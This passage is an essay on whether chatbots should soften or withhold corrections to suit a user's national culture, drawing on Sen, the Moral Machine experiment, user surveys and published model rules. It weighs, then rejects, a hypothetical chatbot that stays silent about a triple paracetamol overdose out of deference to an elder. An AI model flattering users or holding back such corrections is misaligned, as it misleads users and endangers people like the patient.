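Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, replied in his lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, home to about 60 per cent of the world's people, had no single set of values. He also found support for tolerance and dissent in old Asian traditions. The Indian emperor Ashoka called for tolerance of all sects in the third century BCE. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." That answer is a reason to doubt that a chatbot should let errors pass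 out of respect for Confucian culture.

Sen also saw little general evidence that authoritarian rule makes countries grow faster, and he cited Botswana as a democracy that had grown quickly. He added that no democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a major famine, partly because newspapers and opposition parties tell the government unwelcome facts. If he is right, open disagreement is useful even to people who would prefer a society with less of it.

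Sen's historical examples, such as Confucius, don't show what people in Singapore want today, any more than Plato shows what Greeks want. A good survey might well find that most Singaporeans put order first. But that finding would not refute Sen's main point, which was that the importance of basic rights does not depend on a region's traditions.

A defender of Lee could answer that every society restricts individuals for the common good, and that the people who live there should decide how much. This is persuasive for rules about loud music after ten at night, but much less so for jailing a government's critics, because they also live there and prison keeps them out of the decision. The fourth premise has the same weakness, since the majority's wishes can settle many questions of manners but can't alone justify what the majority does to everyone else.

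### Whom a self-driving car should spare

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to compare moral preferences about machines across countries. On its website, visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die either way. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

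Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Visitors from individualist countries more strongly preferred saving the larger number. Those from collectivist countries showed a weaker preference for sparing the young, which Awad and colleagues linked to respect for older people. They thought this split could be a serious obstacle to a universal ethics for machines.

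Critics doubted that the website had measured what people want. Visitors chose whether to take part, and many were young, educated men. Most of the dilemmas also forced them to favour somebody. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat the two sides equally, most of them wanted it to ignore features such as age and sex. Similarly, GPT-4o's apparent preferences between nationalities vanished when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral answer. Awad and colleagues defended their method, and a forced choice can reveal which way people lean, but it is a poor basis for programming a car if people would rather not act on that preference.

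Even perfect data would not settle the moral question. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled out choosing victims by age or any other personal feature, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest on the website. A manufacturer that matched national averages would have to reprogram its cars at each border, and a 70-year-old's chances of surviving a brake failure would depend on which country she was in. Awad and colleagues argued only that policymakers should know what public opinion is, not that it should decide such matters.

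### What people want from AI

The third premise, that people want from machines what they value among themselves, is the easiest to test. In an early study, *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) started from Markus and Kitayama's two kinds of self. They asked 348 people to imagine an ideal future AI for a purpose such as managing a home or protecting wildlife, and to rate two things from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important").

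| How important is it to… | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| control what the AI does | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| feel a sense of connection with it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

The groups differed more about connection than about control, which the Chinese respondents also considered fairly important. When participants then chose between pairs of descriptions, about half of the Chinese respondents, but only a fifth of the European Americans, preferred an AI that interacts with people on its own terms. This doesn't fit the idea that collectivist users want a deferential machine, although people who want an AI with a will of its own may not want it to contradict them. The samples were small, and the Chinese one was younger and 70 per cent male. Ge and colleagues controlled for age and sex, but they don't know whether such preferences predict how people treat a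 real AI.

In the main experiment of a later study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Some versions had a human name, used emojis and slang, and varied their response speed. Some were also warmer and asked friendly follow-up questions. Across all six countries, the most humanlike version earned no more trust than the least humanlike one in a game where participants decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot.

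The countries seemed to differ, however. In Brazil, humanlike design increased reported trust. In Japan, reported trust was lower with the version that had a human name and casual style but no added warmth. Hofstede's individualism scores for the two countries are only eight points apart, so a developer who relied on them would have expected similar reactions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory, since each version had only about 100 users per country. More trust is not always better, because a chatbot can be wrong.

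Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people who had each written a few sentences of instructions for an AI in their own words. The dataset covers 75 countries. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49 per cent, and nobody asked for less of it. Politeness came up in 22 per cent of the answers. Only two people asked for anything the researchers classed as collaboration or collectivism, and one mentioned honouring elders.

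The others may still hold those values, since people wrote down what came to mind and may not have thought of respect for elders as something to request from software. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and very few were from Africa, Latin America or Asia. There were a few regional differences. Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and people from Germanic Europe were about 21 points more likely to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. People with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

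People who asked for truth also meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. And people don't always choose what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at 50 conversations from the same dataset and found 12 replies that contained factual claims. Nine of those replies had at least one error, and in two cases the user preferred the reply with the most mistakes. A developer who trains a model on such choices may give people less of the accuracy they say they want.

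The largest of these studies is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 27 per cent, and was near the top in almost every region. Eleven per cent worried that AI is too agreeable. Some regional differences looked cultural. East Asians were the most likely to hope that AI would make them financially independent, and often connected this with duties to their families. One Korean user wanted money for their parents' retirement. Here a collectivist value affected what the user wanted AI for, which may have little to do with how they want it to speak. Anthropic interviewed only its own active users, and Claude also classified their answers.

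None of these studies asked people in different countries how they want a machine to correct them. The evidence gives developers some reason to think that users everywhere want accurate answers, but little basis for judging how much users want corrections softened.

### What developers' rules allow

Developers have to decide how far a model should adapt to a country while this question remains open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives each rule a level of authority. The lowest level is "guideline", which context alone can override. For example, if someone asks for a realistic pirate, the model may swear without explicit permission. In ChatGPT, adapting to a country must never override a rule above guideline level unless the law requires it.

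The rule against misleading users takes priority over local custom. It also covers withholding information that would materially change what the user believes, so a local preference for hints doesn't justify leaving out a correction. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says localization can affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. The company promises to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A government can therefore change what ChatGPT says in ways that custom can't. This matters if the government claims to speak for the culture, as in the Asian values debate.

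For moral questions, OpenAI tells its models to describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, generally without taking a side. One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good reply explains why many communities value it and mentions that some of its rulings have conflicted with human rights standards. A bad one says modern courts should probably replace it. However, if a user asks whether slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that slavery is wrong.

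This compromise is sensible, but it leaves hard cases between the two. Many people see a family's role in choosing a daughter's husband as a tradition that deserves respect. But if she has refused and her family insists, they are violating her rights. A model has to distinguish these cases from the user's description, and people rarely describe their own family's conduct as a violation.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticise Anthropic's 2023 principles for reducing cultural variety to instructions such as choosing the reply least likely to offend "a non-western audience". That instruction treats most of the world as one audience, and a plain correction might offend some of those people. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which is much closer to OpenAI's distinction between tone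 and substance.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its published rules, and it keeps revising them, for instance in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In practice, a change of tone can also change the substance, as when a correction is so soft that the reader misses it.

### A dangerous dose

Wei lives in Singapore, which scores 20 on Hofstede's individualism scale. His father has a fever. Wei tells a chatbot that his aunt, a retired nurse, has advised the family to give his father two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol every two hours. He asks only for a chart to track the doses, not whether they are safe.

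The aunt's schedule adds up to 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult maximum of 4 grams. An overdose of this size can destroy the liver, and the patient may feel fairly well at first.

A developer who followed the argument from averages might reason that most Singaporeans value harmony and respect for elders, so the chatbot should avoid contradicting the aunt. The factual premises could all be true, and Wei may respect his aunt deeply and want the chatbot to be polite about her. But wanting politeness doesn't mean he would rather not know that the dose is dangerous. His father also bears the risk and isn't the one using the chatbot. Even if Wei had asked it never to contradict his family, that would not be a good reason to keep quiet about the danger.

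The chatbot can still adapt a good deal.

| Part of the reply | What may vary with the user | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Formality, and whether to begin with "please" | It comes first and says not to give this dose |
| Explanation | How much detail to include | The dose is three times the daily limit and can cause liver failure |
| The aunt | Whether to mention her, and how warmly | The reply does not suggest that her advice was safe |
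| Next step | Help with raising the matter in the family | If he has already taken too much, get medical help now, even if he feels well |

The chatbot might add that Wei's aunt may have been thinking of a different medicine or schedule. Wei could then raise the mistake without humiliating her, and the warning would be no weaker. Praising her advice before correcting it would be riskier, because readers often overlook a correction that follows agreement.

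A blunt correction could also be dangerous, since Wei might defend his aunt and ignore it, so the chatbot should choose its tone carefully. Researchers could test different versions of the reply by showing them to people in Singapore and asking what dose they would give. If a gentler version worked as well as a blunt one, the chatbot should use it, but politeness would not make up for leaving more people thinking that the aunt's schedule was safe. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided sensitive topics such as health, so their experiments can't show which version would work better here.

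When an error is less serious, a developer can give more weight to manners. A student who is wrong about sunspots should still learn the right figure, but it does little harm if she needs a second message to understand it. If Wei asked whether to move abroad while his father was ill, there would be no factual error to correct, so his own sense of duty should shape the advice as well as its tone.

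### Alternatives to country scores

The most direct alternative is for the chatbot to ask a new user whether to point out mistakes plainly or gently, and remember the answer. Her own opinion would then replace guesses about her country and about what its people want from machines. However, some people won't know what they prefer until they have seen both, and too many questions would be annoying. In an emergency, the chatbot should correct the mistake first and ask about style later.

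There is some evidence that models give more fitting answers when they ask users about their background. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, describes an experiment in which six models recommended recipes to simulated users based on ten volunteers. Over 1,200 conversations, the Llama models asked better questions and gave more fitting recipes. One model, Aya-8B, improved only when the researchers told it to ask about the user's background. Seven of the volunteers read some of the conversations and ranked them much as the automated judge had, but they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés. The Llama models may also have given better recipes for reasons unrelated to their questions.

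Local raters can notice things that a user would not think to mention, such as a reply that sounds like a scolding teacher. But a handful of people cannot represent a country, so a developer should recruit people of different ages and classes, including minorities, and look at how much they disagree instead of keeping only the majority's answer. Raters should also judge only what they know about. People in Singapore can say whether the reply to Wei is rude, but a pharmacist should check the dose.

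A third option is to give the model a norm for the particular situation. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Models had to decide whether the behaviour in each story followed the local norm, broke it, or did neither. Seven small models gave the right answer 49 per cent of the time on average without the relevant norm, and 67 per cent with it. A larger model improved from 56 to 79 per cent.

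The comparison makes this method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers had already picked the right norm for each story. A chatbot would have to find the norm itself, and for many situations nobody has written one down. The stories also test only whether a model recognises a norm, which leaves open whether the norm is fair. Still, a sentence about how people in Singapore usually raise a mistake with an older relative would help the chatbot much more with Wei's aunt than the number 20 does.

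A country score may have some use when the chatbot has no other information about the user and little depends on the result, such as when choosing between a formal and a casual greeting. Even then, the user's first message is probably a better guide.
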